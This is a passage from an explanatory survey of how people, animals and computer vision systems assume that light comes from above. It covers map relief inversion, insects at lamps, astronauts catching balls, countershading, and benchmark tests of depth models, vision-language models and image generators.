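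A visual system could contain several priors, each of them real, so none of this refutes realism. But realists value priors partly because one prior can explain many results. If researchers have to add another prior whenever two tasks give different results, a collection of priors explains little more than a set of look-up tables would. Training people on only some discs would better test whether the visual system works like the calculator or the table. Suppose people touched only discs whose bright edge was 90 to 120 degrees to the right of the top, and these always felt like bumps. If the visual system works like the calculator and moves its assumed light 30 degrees to the right, people should start to see dents in discs whose bright edge is 60 to 90 degrees to the left, even though they never touched those discs. If it works like the table, only the discs they touched should look different.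 The 2010 touch experiment cannot distinguish between the two because it trained people on all 24 directions of shading.

### A creature moved to a world lit from below

Philosophers have also used changed surroundings to ask what makes a perception correct. In *Individualism and Psychology* (1986), Burge imagined a person who often sees small shadows and correctly sees them as shadows. Occasionally, a crack of the same size affects the person's eyes in the same way, and the person mistakes it for a shadow. Burge also imagined a physically identical person in a world with different optical laws, where such shadows are never visible and only cracks have that effect. Since this second person has encountered only cracks, Burge concluded that he correctly sees them as cracks. Although the two people's brains are the same, their visual states represent different things because their surroundings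 differ. Burge argued that Marr's theory supports this conclusion because it explains vision by reference to the environment where it normally works.

Gabriel Segal replied in *Seeing What Is Not There* (1989) that both people's visual states represent "crackdows", a word he coined for anything that is either a crack or a shadow. Neither person can tell cracks from shadows by sight, so in Segal's view nothing justifies saying that one represents shadows and the other cracks. On this account, the person who meets an occasional crack makes no visual mistake about it.

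Frances Egan took a third position in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (1991), arguing that the mathematical function a system computes is what matters to a computational theory like Marr's. An early stage in Marr's theory smooths the image and finds where its brightness changes sharply, and it would do the same calculation in any world. Descriptions such as "represents a shadow" connect the calculation to the surroundings and help explain why it is useful there, but they do not determine which calculation it is.

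The same three accounts give different answers about a creature that grew up under overhead light and has just arrived in a world lit from below. When it looks at a dent that is bright at the top, its visual system enters the state that used to accompany bumps. According to Burge, that state still represents a bump because of the conditions in which it arose, so the creature misperceives. Rescorla agrees, and says that a prior that no longer fits should be expected to produce inaccurate shape estimates under light from below. Applied to this case, Segal's approach would give the state a broader content, "bump lit from above or dent lit from below", and the creature would be right in both worlds. According to Egan, the creature does the same calculation as before, and calling the result a misperception describes how badly that calculation suits the new world.

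Segal's reply is less convincing for bumps than for cracks. His two people cannot tell cracks from shadows, but a creature with hands can feel the difference between a bump and a dent. If it mistakes a dent for a bump, it reaches out to grasp something and finds a hollow. The visual state leads it to expect a bump in particular, so the broader content does not explain why it reached as it did or why it failed.

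Touch also helps determine when the creature's perceptions become correct. The state represents a bump as long as it makes the creature reach for one, however many years pass. The creature starts to see correctly once its visual system revises the assumption and dents produce the state that represents dents. People can make part of this adjustment within hours, but the light in the 2004 experiment moved by only 30 degrees, and a world lit from below would require a shift of 180.

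The creature could also adapt without revising the assumption. It could still enter the old state when it looks at a dent, but learn to respond to that state by reaching inwards. After enough of this, it seems more reasonable to say that the state now represents a dent. On Burge's approach, new surroundings can eventually give a state a new content, but the approach doesn't specify when this happens, and any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary. An observer who saw only the creature's reaching could not tell which adaptation had happened. The creature's judgements of lightness might help, since a revised assumption about light could change those too.

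Hershberger's ten chickens had lived only with light from below, yet they responded to shading as if it came from above. Whether they were misperceiving depends on whether the history of the species or that of the individual determines what their visual states represent. If the species' history does, the chickens were misperceiving all their lives. If only the individual's history does, their visual states could not have come to represent bumps in the normal way, and it is less clear that they were wrong. The chickens' behaviour favours the first reading, because they used the shading to tell convex from concave and got it wrong.

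### Inspecting and changing the assumption

The dispute also affects whether researchers can measure and change the assumption. If the visual system stores the assumed direction of light as a separate quantity, a researcher could in principle find, read and change it, and every judgement that uses it would change accordingly. If the assumption exists only in the way many connections work together, there may be no separate value to read, and correcting one judgement may leave others wrong or disturb something unrelated.

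Even if priors are real mental states, the brain may not store them explicitly. Rescorla points out that a quantity could fall in infinitely many ranges, so a brain cannot list a separate probability for each and would have to encode them indirectly. In one proposal, each neuron in a group has a preferred value, and the number of times it fires sets the weight given to that value. Suppose three neurons have preferred light directions of 40 degrees to the left, straight up and 40 degrees to the right, and they fire 30, 60 and 10 times. The weighted average is 8 degrees to the left. Doubling every count leaves the direction the same but halves the variance, so the assumption becomes firmer. In another proposal, random fluctuations in a neuron's voltage act as samples from the probability distribution. Neuroscientists have shown with detailed models that such schemes could work, but have not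 confirmed that the brain uses any particular one.

A prior could therefore be real and still have no single location, so showing that it exists is a separate task from finding it. In the voting scheme, no neuron contains the value "8 degrees to the left", and to find it a researcher would have to record the whole group and know the rule for combining the votes. *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science* makes a related distinction between models that claim certain states exist and models that are only useful devices. Either kind can include or leave out the neural mechanism.

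The training experiments are the closest anyone has come to editing the human assumption. Champion and Adams's training did not carry over to visual search, and it also altered the preference for convexity. Touching the discs may have taught people two things at once, so the change in that preference does not prove that the brain stores the two assumptions together. Still, these results mean that anyone who tries to change such an assumption, in a person or in the weights of an artificial network, has to check each judgement that might depend on it, because a change in one does not show that the others have changed.

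## How people and animals misperceive when conditions change

An assumption about the environment can be wrong for a single scene, such as a photograph lit from the bottom of the page, and right for everything else a person sees that day. It can also be wrong all the time because the surroundings have changed for good, as they did for night-flying insects when people began to light lamps. In other cases, the surroundings are normal but another organism has evolved markings that mislead the viewer. In the laboratory, touch corrected people's assumption about the direction of light within hours, but elsewhere such feedback is often missing or misleading.

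### Craters that look like hills

In many satellite photographs, a crater looks like a bump. These photographs usually have north at the top, and north of the tropics the midday sun is in the south, so the light comes from the bottom of the picture. It falls most directly on the crater's northern wall, which slopes down towards the south. The crater is therefore bright at the top and dark at the bottom, as a hill would be if it were lit from the top. A real hill in the same photograph is bright at the bottom and looks like a hollow. Many imaging satellites pass over in mid-morning, when the sun is in the south-east and the light comes from the bottom right.

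Cartographers use the term relief inversion for the illusion in which valleys look like ridges and ridges look like valleys. It occurs when viewers assume that light comes from the top of an image but the terrain was lit from the bottom. South of the tropics, the assumption is correct for midday images with north at the top, because the midday sun is in the north. Geography Realm's *Relief Inversion* lists a 2024 study by Bernabé-Poveda and colleagues, which found inversion less common in images from just south of the Equator than in images from the Equator itself.

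Cartographers who shade maps by computer can put the light anywhere. By convention they put it in the north-west, 45 degrees above the horizon, although the sun is rarely in that part of the sky in the northern hemisphere. Biland and Çöltekin (2016), in *An empirical assessment of the impact of the light direction*, attribute the convention to decades of experience among mapmakers, who did not expect this light to cause inversion, where ridges look like valleys and valleys like ridges. North-west is the top left of the page, so the convention also fits people's bias towards assuming that light comes from the left, which psychologists have measured with shaded discs.

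Biland and Çöltekin tested the convention on 27 people with maps of eight real landscapes, four with a marked valley and four with a marked ridge. They mapped each landscape under 16 light directions, 22.5 degrees apart, for a total of 128 maps. Participants rated each landform on a five-point scale from clearly a valley to clearly a ridge.

| Direction of the light | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| North-west | 79.7% |
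| North-north-west | 96.3% |
| North | 88% |

When the light came from the south, people mostly saw valleys as ridges and ridges as valleys. Correct and incorrect answers were equally common when the light came from about 82 degrees left of north or about 68 degrees right of north. The midpoint is about 7 degrees left of north. A curve fitted to the accuracy scores peaked at 13.4 degrees left. Both figures are smaller than the leftward bias that Sun found with visual search.

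When Biland and Çöltekin compared answers for the same person and landscape, 16 were wrong under north-west light but right under north-north-west light, and none showed the reverse. The choice of landscapes may have exaggerated the difference. If a valley runs parallel to the light, both its sides are equally bright and the shading reveals little about its shape. Two of the eight landforms ran roughly north to south and two ran roughly north-west to south-east, so north light and north-west light were each nearly parallel to two landforms, while north-north-west light was parallel to none. *Landform perception accuracy in shaded relief maps* (2018) describes a replication in South Africa that broadly confirmed the advantage of north-north-west and north over north-west. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to the first group of people, but it may still depend on the landscapes.

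Participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whatever the light's direction, they chose one of the two most confident ratings about 60 per cent of the time and called the landform ambiguous only about 5 per cent. Biland and Çöltekin suggest that knowing the true position of the light may not be enough to reverse what a person sees. Other cues may help more. For maps lit from the south, the cartographer Eduard Imhof recommended adding rivers and vegetation and tinting the lit slopes yellow.

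### Insects around artificial lights

For as long as insects have flown, the sky has normally been the brightest part of their surroundings, even at night. Most flying insects have a reflex, called the dorsal light response, that turns their backs towards the brightest region they can see and helps them stay upright. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* that this reflex also explains why insects circle lamps.

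They filmed wild insects in Costa Rica with a pair of high-speed cameras, usually at 500 frames a second, and used infrared light that the insects presumably could not see. The two views allowed them to reconstruct flight paths in three dimensions. In 477 recordings, they saw three unusual flight patterns:

- Orbiting: the insect circled the lamp at a steady speed, leaning towards it.
- Stalling: the insect climbed steeply while facing away from the lamp, until it lost its speed.
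- Inverting: the insect flew over the lamp, turned upside down and dived towards the ground.

In each case, the insect's back pointed towards the lamp. To measure the tilt, Fabian and colleagues glued a tiny frame with three reflective markers to each insect's back and tracked it inside a tent two metres across. They scored the tilt from −1 (directly away from the lamp) to 1 (directly towards it). Two species of dragonfly and two kinds of moth averaged between 0.79 and 0.84. In the dark, one of the dragonfly species averaged 0.17.

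The tilt can produce circling because an insect's wings push it mostly in the direction its back faces. In level flight, this force holds the insect up. When the insect tilts its back towards a lamp beside it, part of the force pushes it towards the lamp and curves its path, as when an aeroplane banks. Fabian and colleagues simulated 300 five-second flights with this reflex, and on average the simulated insects got no farther from the lamp. Without the reflex, they moved away at a median of 1.85 metres a second.

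The way insects fly around lamps conflicts with a popular older theory that they navigate by the moon and mistake lamps for it. An insect that did this should keep the lamp on the same side of its body. Fabian and colleagues tested this by switching off the lamp an insect was circling and switching on another nearby. In 37 recordings the insect began to circle the second lamp, and in 25 of those it reversed direction, which put the lamp on its other side. The moon theory also doesn't explain why insects turn upside down above a lamp.

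The position of the light matters too. When Fabian and colleagues shone ultraviolet light onto a white sheet on the ground, insects flying above it tumbled and crashed. Insects flew normally beneath a similarly lit sheet stretched overhead, which put the brightest region where the sky would be.

In an evolutionary trap, a cue that used to guide an animal well now leads it to do something harmful, because the environment has changed faster than the animal's response to the cue. The insects' reflex fits this description. Fabian and colleagues put small insects from 13 families in a clear tank and lit it with ultraviolet light from above or below. With the light above, all of them flew up steadily. With the light below, every kind except vinegar flies tipped over soon after take-off and crashed. The experiments measured the loss of control in flight, but not its effect on survival or reproduction.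 Fabian and colleagues cite other research identifying light pollution as a growing contributor to insect declines.

The explanation has several limits. Three oleander hawkmoths flew over the laboratory lamps without trouble, although outdoor lights readily trap the same species. White light from below did not make flies crash, so the colour of the light also matters. The field recordings covered ten orders of insects, but moths and butterflies made up 387 of the 448 recordings sorted by order, and some orders appeared only once. Nobody knows why insects don't tilt towards a low moon in the same way.

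Fabian and colleagues studied insects only near lamps. In an earlier experiment they cite, only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a light ended their flight at the light. Lamps may therefore trap insects that pass close by, without drawing many from farther away.

### Catching a ball in orbit

People have always lived with gravity, so they can expect a falling ball to speed up. In orbit, a ball pushed towards an astronaut's hand keeps the same speed. *Gravity as a Strong Prior* reviews a 2001 study by McIntyre and colleagues, in which astronauts on a space shuttle caught balls moving from the cabin's "ceiling" towards its "floor" at 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres a second. The astronauts caught them all, as the task was designed to allow, but they began to move too early compared with their timing on Earth. They then partly reversed the rotation of their forearms, possibly because they could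 see that the ball was arriving later than expected.

Someone who expects gravity to speed up an approaching ball will move too early to catch it if its speed stays constant. Suppose a catcher starts to move when the ball seems to be 0.2 seconds away. At a steady 0.7 metres a second, the ball covers 14 centimetres in that time, so the catcher should start when it is that far from the hand. A catcher who expects it to accelerate as it would on Earth thinks it will cover 34 centimetres, and so starts at that distance. The ball then takes 0.48 seconds to arrive, so the catcher has moved 0.28 seconds too soon. At 2.7 metres a second, the same expectation makes the catcher only about 0.07 seconds early, because gravity would have less time to change a fast ball's speed over a given distance.

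Astronauts might also start early out of caution in an unfamiliar place. But people on Earth also start too early in virtual reality when a ball moves down at constant speed, which supports the idea that people expect gravity to accelerate the ball.

In an experiment on an aeroplane flying in arcs that gave short periods of weightlessness, people expected balls moving downwards to slow, as if gravity were pulling upwards. Each weightless period followed a period of stronger gravity, and the inner ear may have responded to the sudden change as though the body were being pulled up. Signals from the body can therefore alter what people expect of a falling object, at least briefly.

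### Colouring that hides shape

Many animals have dark backs and pale bellies, a pattern called countershading. Because most light comes from above, an evenly coloured body looks brighter on top, and this shading can reveal its shape to a predator. A dark back reflects less of the strong light from above and a pale belly reflects more of the weak light from below, so the whole body looks equally bright if the colouring matches the light.

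The right pattern depends on the weather, because direct sun produces a greater contrast between top and bottom than a cloudy sky. Suppose that an animal's back receives four times as much light as its belly in sunshine but only twice as much under cloud. Multiplying reflectance by the amount of light gives these brightnesses:

| Colouring | In sunshine: back, belly | Under cloud: back, belly |
|---|---|---|
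| Even: reflectance 0.4 all over | 1.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| Matched to sun: back 0.2, belly 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.8 |
| Matched to cloud: back 0.4, belly 0.8 | 1.6, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 |

A countershading pattern matched to cloudy light leaves an animal's back too bright in sunshine, so the animal still looks like a solid, rounded object lit from above. If the pattern is matched to sunshine instead, the back is too dark under cloud, and the shading suggests a hollow to a viewer who assumes that light comes from overhead.

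In *Is countershading camouflage robust to lighting change due to weather?* (2018), Penacchio, Lovell and Harris tested how closely a countershading pattern has to match the light to camouflage an object. Nine students searched computer images for a smooth, caterpillar-like object among 20 or 40 folded leaves. The lighting imitated a sunny or a cloudy sky, and the object was either evenly coloured or had a pattern calculated for one of the two skies.

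When the pattern matched the light, students took two to four times as long to respond and found the object about half as often. An object with a pattern made for the other sky was almost as easy to find as an evenly coloured one, although the pattern hid it slightly better in some comparisons. The two skies were near opposite extremes, so the experiment doesn't show how well an intermediate pattern would work in changeable weather.

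Penacchio and colleagues also describe a field test in which they and other researchers put paper cylinders containing food in a British woodland. Wild birds attacked fewer of the cylinders whose countershading matched the weather. The differences were much smaller than in the laboratory, where shading was almost the only clue. The students may have been slower because the object no longer looked rounded or because it blended into the background. Penacchio and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the benefit of countershading is better established than the reason for it.

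### Markings that imitate relief

Countershading removes the shading that a solid body normally has. Some animals' markings do the opposite and make a flat surface look solid, at least to people. The male great argus, a pheasant from south-east Asia, has rows of shaded eyespots on his wing feathers, and he holds these feathers upright in front of a female during courtship. Charles Darwin noticed more than 150 years ago that the eyespots look like balls lit from above.

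Firkins and Kelley (2022), in *Does shading on great argus Argusianus argus feathers create a three-dimensional illusion?*, tested whether birds might see them this way too, using domestic chickens in place of female arguses. They used mealworm rewards to train ten chickens to choose pictures of bumps and ten to choose pictures of dents. Each chicken then saw two copies of an argus eyespot, one upright and one upside down. If the eyespots looked solid to the chickens, those trained on bumps should have chosen the upright copy and those trained on dents the upside-down one. Seventeen of the 20 chose as predicted, which would be unlikely if they had been guessing.

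The chickens could have made these choices without seeing any relief. Some training pictures of bumps had a glossy highlight in the upper half, and some of dents had one in the lower half. A chicken could have learned to use the highlight's position and applied the same rule to the eyespots. Two of the 26 training pictures also closely resembled the eyespots. Firkins and Kelley acknowledge both problems and suggest using training pictures lit from the side. Even if the chickens did see relief, the experiment does not show that female arguses see it or that it affects their choice of mate.

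The evidence for moths is weaker still. The green fruit-piercing moth has nearly flat wings with markings that look to people like a curled leaf. Jospin, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing illusory camouflage patterns on moth wings using computer vision*, studied this moth and five others with computer programs that estimate depth from a single photograph. Some programs detected false relief in wings that look strongly three-dimensional to people. This shows that the markings contain misleading information about depth, but not that it would mislead a bird.

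Jospin and colleagues say it is unclear whether markings that create an illusion of depth deceive animals. Studies with wild birds have found some evidence that markings that visually break up an animal's surface improve camouflage, but no evidence that illusory depth gives the same survival advantage. A leaf-like moth could also escape notice because its colours and outline resemble a leaf, whether or not the bird sees depth in its markings.

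### What it takes to correct the mistake

People do not always revise an assumption after an obvious mistake. In the shuttle experiment, the astronauts still moved too early on the fifteenth day, although their movements had become smoother. They caught the balls anyway, so the error had little effect. Similarly, people in the touch experiments who made no mistakes learned much less.

People can also correct their behaviour without changing the assumption behind it. *Gravity as a Strong Prior* describes experiments in which Zago and colleagues had people on Earth punch a falling ball while a screen showed it moving at constant speed. Their timing improved within five or six trials, then levelled off before it matched their timing with normal gravity. Practice did not make them worse with normally accelerating balls, which suggests that they still expected gravity. They may have learned only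 to wait longer before moving. Critics have pointed out that the ball on the screen and the real ball behind it reached the target at different speeds, which makes the results harder to interpret.

Feedback can itself be wrong. In *Kinematic signatures in reaching movements during spaceflight*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied 12 Chinese astronauts who reached quickly for targets on a tablet before, during and after missions of three or six months. In orbit, their hands accelerated less at first, and they made more corrections before reaching the target. Zhang and colleagues argue that the astronauts underestimated the mass of their own arms. On Earth, a heavier arm takes more effort to hold up, but in orbit an arm weighs nothing and is still just as hard to accelerate.

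The astronauts had still not adapted when they were tested in orbit, at least three weeks after launch. On Earth, people with a weight strapped to the forearm adapt within tens of attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the astronauts could not do the same because their arms kept feeling light. However, weightlessness also changes muscle activity, which could have contributed to the slower movements.

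Other adjustments happen, but slowly. Neuroscience News' *Why the Brain Can’t Forget Earth’s Gravity in Space* summarises a study in which astronauts gripped objects too hard in orbit and adjusted over several months. After they returned to Earth, they needed weeks to readjust.

Insects near a lamp get immediate, forceful feedback, but it doesn't seem to help them in the short term. Fabian and colleagues saw insects recover below a lamp, climb above it and turn upside down again. Their recordings typically lasted a couple of seconds, so they cannot show whether an insect learns over a night. Natural selection could weaken the reflex over many generations, but an insect would still need some way to tell which way is up. People can change the lights much faster, and Fabian and colleagues recommend reducing unnecessary, unshielded and upward-facing lamps and ground reflections.

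Someone looking at a satellite photograph usually gets no feedback on whether an apparent ridge is really a valley, because they never walk across the landscape. They can correct the mistake at once by turning the photograph so that the light comes from the top, but they may misread the next photograph in the same way.

Predators learn only from the prey they notice. Firkins and Kelley's chickens learned which shaded pictures to choose in about 11 trials on average, because each choice led to a mealworm or to nothing. But a bird gets no feedback when it overlooks a countershaded caterpillar. If birds become better at finding such caterpillars, the ones they still overlook will leave more offspring, and the pattern the birds have to detect will change.

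## Assumptions about light and depth in machine vision

Camera images are ambiguous in the same way as the images in our eyes, so a program that recovers shape from shading needs assumptions too. A programmer can write them in, for example as a rule that light usually comes from above, or the program can learn them if most of its training images are lit from above. A programmer can read and change a written rule, but finding a learned assumption takes experiments much like those that psychologists run on people.

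### Assumptions that programmers write down

Berthold Horn turned shape from shading into a problem for computers in 1970, with a method for finding the shape of a smooth, opaque object from one view. *Shape, Illumination, and Reflectance from Shading* (Barron and Malik, 2020) dates the formulation to 1975 and notes that researchers in other fields already knew the problem as photoclinometry. In the traditional form of the problem, the programmer specifies where the light is and how much of it the surface reflects, and the program solves the shading equation for the shape. If the programmer specifies light from the bottom of the picture when it came from the top, the program can return a dent where there was a bump.

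Barron and Malik wrote a program called SIRFS, short for "shape, illumination, and reflectance from shading", that works out the light and the paint as well as the shape. They explain it with a story about a workshop. A painter, a sculptor and a lighting designer could each reproduce almost any picture alone, but a prudent manager shares out the work so that it takes the least effort. SIRFS likewise looks for the most probable combination of paint, shape and light that reproduces the image:

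maximise P(R) × P(Z) × P(L), subject to I = R + S(Z, L)

I is the image, R the reflectance, Z the depth at each point and L the lighting. S(Z, L) is the shading that a surface with those depths would have under that lighting. A pixel with brightness 0.4 could show paint of reflectance 0.8 with a shading of 0.5, or paint of reflectance 0.5 with a shading of 0.8. I, R and S are logarithms, which turn the multiplication in the shading equation into addition. Given a proposed shape and lighting, the program subtracts the shading from the image to find the reflectance.

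The term P(L) is the program's assumption about light. Han and colleagues point out that SIRFS uses one lighting prior for natural scenes and another for laboratory scenes, so the user has to know which kind of scene the photograph shows.

Suppose, for simplicity, that light can come only from above or below, and that the natural prior gives these directions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. SIRFS adds the negative logarithms of an explanation's probabilities and chooses the explanation with the lowest total. Light from above adds 0.22 to the total, and light from below adds 1.61. If a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below explain the image equally well, the program returns the bump. If the laboratory prior gives each direction a probability of 0.5, both add the same amount, and the choice depends on the assumptions about shape and paint.

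In SIRFS, Barron and Malik decided that the reflectance prior should favour neighbouring points with the same paint, a small number of colours overall, and common colours such as white and green over neon pink. They then fitted the numerical details to example images. The boundary between assumptions written by hand and those learned from data is therefore not sharp, but the lighting assumption in SIRFS is still a separate term that a programmer can inspect or replace.

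SIRFS returns only its best explanation. If a bump has a probability of 0.51 and a dent 0.49, the user gets a bump, with no sign that a dent was almost as likely.

### Changing only the light in the training images

Han and colleagues built a model that can produce several shapes from the same image, which makes its assumptions easier to measure. It is a diffusion model, a network that generates an output by removing random noise step by step. During training, the researchers added noise to the correct surface normals for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels and trained the network to identify the noise, using the patch's shading as a guide. The trained network turns pure noise into surface normals in 50 steps. Different starting noise can lead to different shapes that fit the same shading, so repeated runs show how readily the model produces bumps and dents.

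The program then joins many small patches into one surface. It penalises abrupt changes in curvature where patches meet, and it works at several resolutions to avoid settling on a poor fit. It calculates which light direction best explains each patch, given the shape it has found there so far. It sorts these directions into two groups and reverses the relief of the patches in the smaller group. This makes the light roughly consistent across the picture without favouring any particular direction.

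For an image of four shaded circles, the model produced the two interpretations that people see. With the lighting step switched off, parts of an image could flip between bump and dent independently of each other.

Han and colleagues tested whether training images could teach the model an assumption about light by training two versions on the same shapes. In both sets of images, the light came from within 60 degrees of the viewer's line of sight. In one set, it came from above and below equally often, while in the other it came from above in 80 per cent of images. They ran each version 50 times on an ambiguous image that people usually see as a dent.

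The version trained with balanced lighting produced bumps and dents about equally often. The version trained mostly on light from above produced dents more often, which is consistent with light from above, although nobody had programmed in a rule about overhead light. Both versions had the same design and training shapes, so the lighting is the most likely cause of the difference. The experiments that reared chicks under light from below gave conflicting results.

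However, the experiment used only one test image and one trained network for each kind of lighting, and networks can differ slightly between training runs. Han and colleagues plot the 50 samples but give no counts, so it isn't clear whether the model's preference matched the 80 per cent in its training images. Training several networks at each of several proportions, including some with light mostly from below, would show how closely the assumption follows the training data.

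The model also learned a bias toward convex shapes from its training images, because most of the original patches were convex. In their main model, Han and colleagues countered this by adding a copy of each suitable patch with its relief reversed. They then measured how far the model's outputs were from an ideal set in which half were bumps and half were dents. For the four circles, the distance was 12.59 with the reversed copies and 33.79 without.

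Han and colleagues also tested both models on photographs of seven real objects, such as a toy-like frog and pig, and compared the models' surface normals with the true ones. The model trained without reversed copies, which kept the preference for convexity, was more accurate on six of the seven. For the frog, its typical error was 15.56 degrees, against 21.46 degrees for the model trained with them. Han and colleagues suggest that the reversed copies gave the model more possible shapes to search through. Real objects mostly bulge outwards, so a model that expects this is less likely to get their shape wrong.

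### How ready-made models interpret a bump lit from below

Most people who use a vision model did not train it and do not know how its training images were lit. They can still look for an assumption about lighting by testing the model on bumps and dents under different lights. The table shows how often three imaginary systems would be right.

| System | Bump lit from above | Dent lit from above | Bump lit from below | Dent lit from below |
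|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assumes light from above | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always answers "bump" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All three systems average 50 per cent, so a tester has to look at each kind of image separately to distinguish an assumption from a lack of skill. Bumps lit from below are especially useful, because an assumption about light and a preference for convexity lead to opposite answers.

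Han and colleagues included such an image, showing several rounded bumps like cobblestones. SIRFS reconstructed the bumps as dents, as did Marigold and Wonder3D, two models that researchers adapted from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Depth Anything, a model trained on 62 million images to estimate depth, reconstructed them as bumps.

Marigold and Wonder3D also produced dents for two other ambiguous images, for which Depth Anything produced bumps. Han and colleagues conclude that Marigold and Wonder3D tend to have an assumption of light from above "baked in". This is plausible, since most photographs show scenes lit from above, but nobody controlled the lighting in the models' training images. Depth Anything correctly produced bumps for the cobblestones, but a preference for bumps would have given the same result. Testing it on a matching set of dents would help to show whether it had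 used the shading correctly.

The researchers then tested the models on two satellite photographs of craters on Mars, which people often mistake for hills. They ran Marigold and Wonder3D 25 times on each photograph, and each model produced only one of the two readings, crater or mountain. Depth Anything, which always gives the same answer to the same image, also produced only one. The patch-based model produced both. Han and colleagues argue that producing both readings is more useful in astronomy, where new data are expensive, because a scientist who sees both can look for other evidence to choose between them.

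The outputs from Marigold and Wonder3D also contained sharp ridges and steps that were not in the scene. A wrong assumption about light would reverse the relief but not add edges, so these models had at least two problems with the crater images, and correcting the assumed light would fix only one. All the models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

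### Working out where a missing shadow should fall

More recent tests have examined vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models can work out the direction of light from a scene. They started with pairs of photographs taken with and without an object, which let them separate the object and its shadow from the background. From each pair they made one picture with the correct shadow, one with no shadow, and one with the object and shadow mirrored so that the shadow fell the wrong way for the scene. Their test, ShadowBench, uses 458 scenes that passed checks by three people.

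They tested 19 open models and two proprietary ones, GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-pro, which they accessed in June 2026. In one task, the models had to identify whether a visible shadow pointed left, right or towards the bottom of the picture. In another, the shadow was missing and the models had to predict where it would fall. In a third, the models were given the correct and mirrored pictures side by side and had to choose the correct one. The table shows the two proprietary models and the open model that did best with missing shadows.

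| | Visible shadow | Missing shadow | Correct or mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 88.6% | 50.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 46.4% | 54.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 43.8% | 51.9% |
| People | 93.2% | 85.7% | 90.9% |
| Chance | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

The human scores come from only three master's students, who each answered questions about 80 scenes per task, but the gap is large enough to show that the pictures contained much more information about the light than the models used. Neighbouring shadows, the sky and the shading on objects could all show where the missing shadow belonged.

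The direction score is the average of a model's accuracy on each of the three correct answers, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 33.3 per cent. When the shadow was missing, 14 of the 19 open models gave the same direction for at least 80 per cent of the scenes. Gemma-4-26B answered "right" for 84 per cent of these scenes. It was correct for 93 per cent of the shadows that should have fallen to the right, but for only 10 per cent of those that should have fallen to the left.

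Morita and colleagues give the most common answer about the shadow's position for eight of the stronger models, and for seven of them it was "right". A shadow that falls to the right implies light from the left, which is also the direction people favour when they judge shaded discs. This match may be a coincidence. Changing the order of the options made no difference, but a preference for the word "right" would produce the same pattern as an assumption about light. Asking the models to mark the shadow's position on the picture would help separate these explanations.

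Whatever its source, the models' default answer is harder to override than people's assumption about light. Morgenstern and colleagues found that even barely visible lighting cues can override that assumption. The models often gave their default answer even when the scene contained cues that let people score 85.7 per cent. Their main problem is therefore a failure to use the evidence, which a better default would not fix.

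The results from the side-by-side task support this interpretation. Each pair of pictures appeared twice, with the positions swapped the second time. Eleven of the 19 open models chose the picture in the same position at least 90 per cent of the time, regardless of which was correct. Gemini-3.1-pro did better, answering correctly both times for 45.5 per cent of the pairs, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

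When choosing between a picture with the correct shadow and one with no shadow, the open models were right about 80 per cent of the time. They could apparently detect that an object on the ground should have a shadow without working out where it should fall. They might instead have chosen the picture that looked more complete, which would require no knowledge of light.

Prompting the models to reason in writing before they answered raised the average score for missing shadows by only 0.4 percentage points. Adding an image generator helped much more. The vision-language model wrote a request for a shadow without specifying its direction, the generator FLUX.1-Kontext-dev drew the shadow, and the vision-language model reported where it pointed. The average score of the 19 open models rose from 35.6 to 58.9 per cent, and the two best reached 79.7 per cent.

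Drawing a shadow and reading its direction helps only if the generator puts the shadow in the right place. Morita and colleagues confirmed this by supplying shadows in random directions, which lowered the score to 30.7 per cent. Three human judges found that the generator had put the shadow in the correct direction in 85.9 per cent of scenes. Morita and colleagues suggest that generators learn about shadows because they are trained to reproduce realistic images, while vision-language models only have to produce text. They have not yet tested this by adding image generation to the training of a vision-language model.

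Despite poor results with shadows, a vision-language model can match people at recognising a material under new lighting, a task that does not require working out where the light is. In *APPCON-BENCH*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) showed people and 12 open models a reference object and asked which of two others was made of the same material. When the lighting differed between the reference and the other two, the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right 79.9 per cent of the time and people 77.3 per cent. When the shape differed instead, people were ahead by 83.1 to 74.1 per cent.

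### Testing image generators with a grey ball

Image generators have to light every picture they make. *Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 16 of them match the light in a real room. The researchers used about 1,000 indoor scenes, each photographed many times with a flash pointing in different directions. They covered a matte grey ball in each photograph with a flat grey circle and asked the generator to replace it with a new ball, shaded to match the room. They then estimated the direction of the light from the drawn ball and compared it with the direction for the real ball.

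The median error ranged from 11.38 degrees for FLUX.1 Fill to 34.84 degrees for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The best result is close to the limit of what the method can measure, because the estimate from shading was off by 9.35 degrees even on photographs of the real balls. Neither newer nor larger generators were consistently better. Giroux and colleagues think developers train generators to make attractive images, so accurate lighting is only a by-product.

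The generators did not simply use one default light, which would have made the two balls in each room look alike. The balls were in different places, so a nearby flash reached them from slightly different angles. For 12 of the 16 generators, the difference in lighting angle between the two drawn balls was typically within 5 degrees of the real difference.

The generators' accuracy depended on where the light was. The median error, averaged across the better generators, was about 12 degrees for light from the front or the top, 20 to 23 degrees for light from either side, and 42 degrees for light from above and behind the ball. The generators tended to draw the light too close to the camera's direction when it came from far to one side. This could be an assumption learned from photographs taken with the light behind the photographer, but Giroux and colleagues did not examine the training images.

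Evidence about light from above is mixed. When Giroux and colleagues estimated the height of the light, they found that the generators tended to place it too low. In their mathematical summary of the whole shading pattern, however, the drawn balls seemed to have more light from above than the real ones. They advise caution about this summary because only half of each ball is visible and the calculation cannot fully separate some of the patterns it measures.

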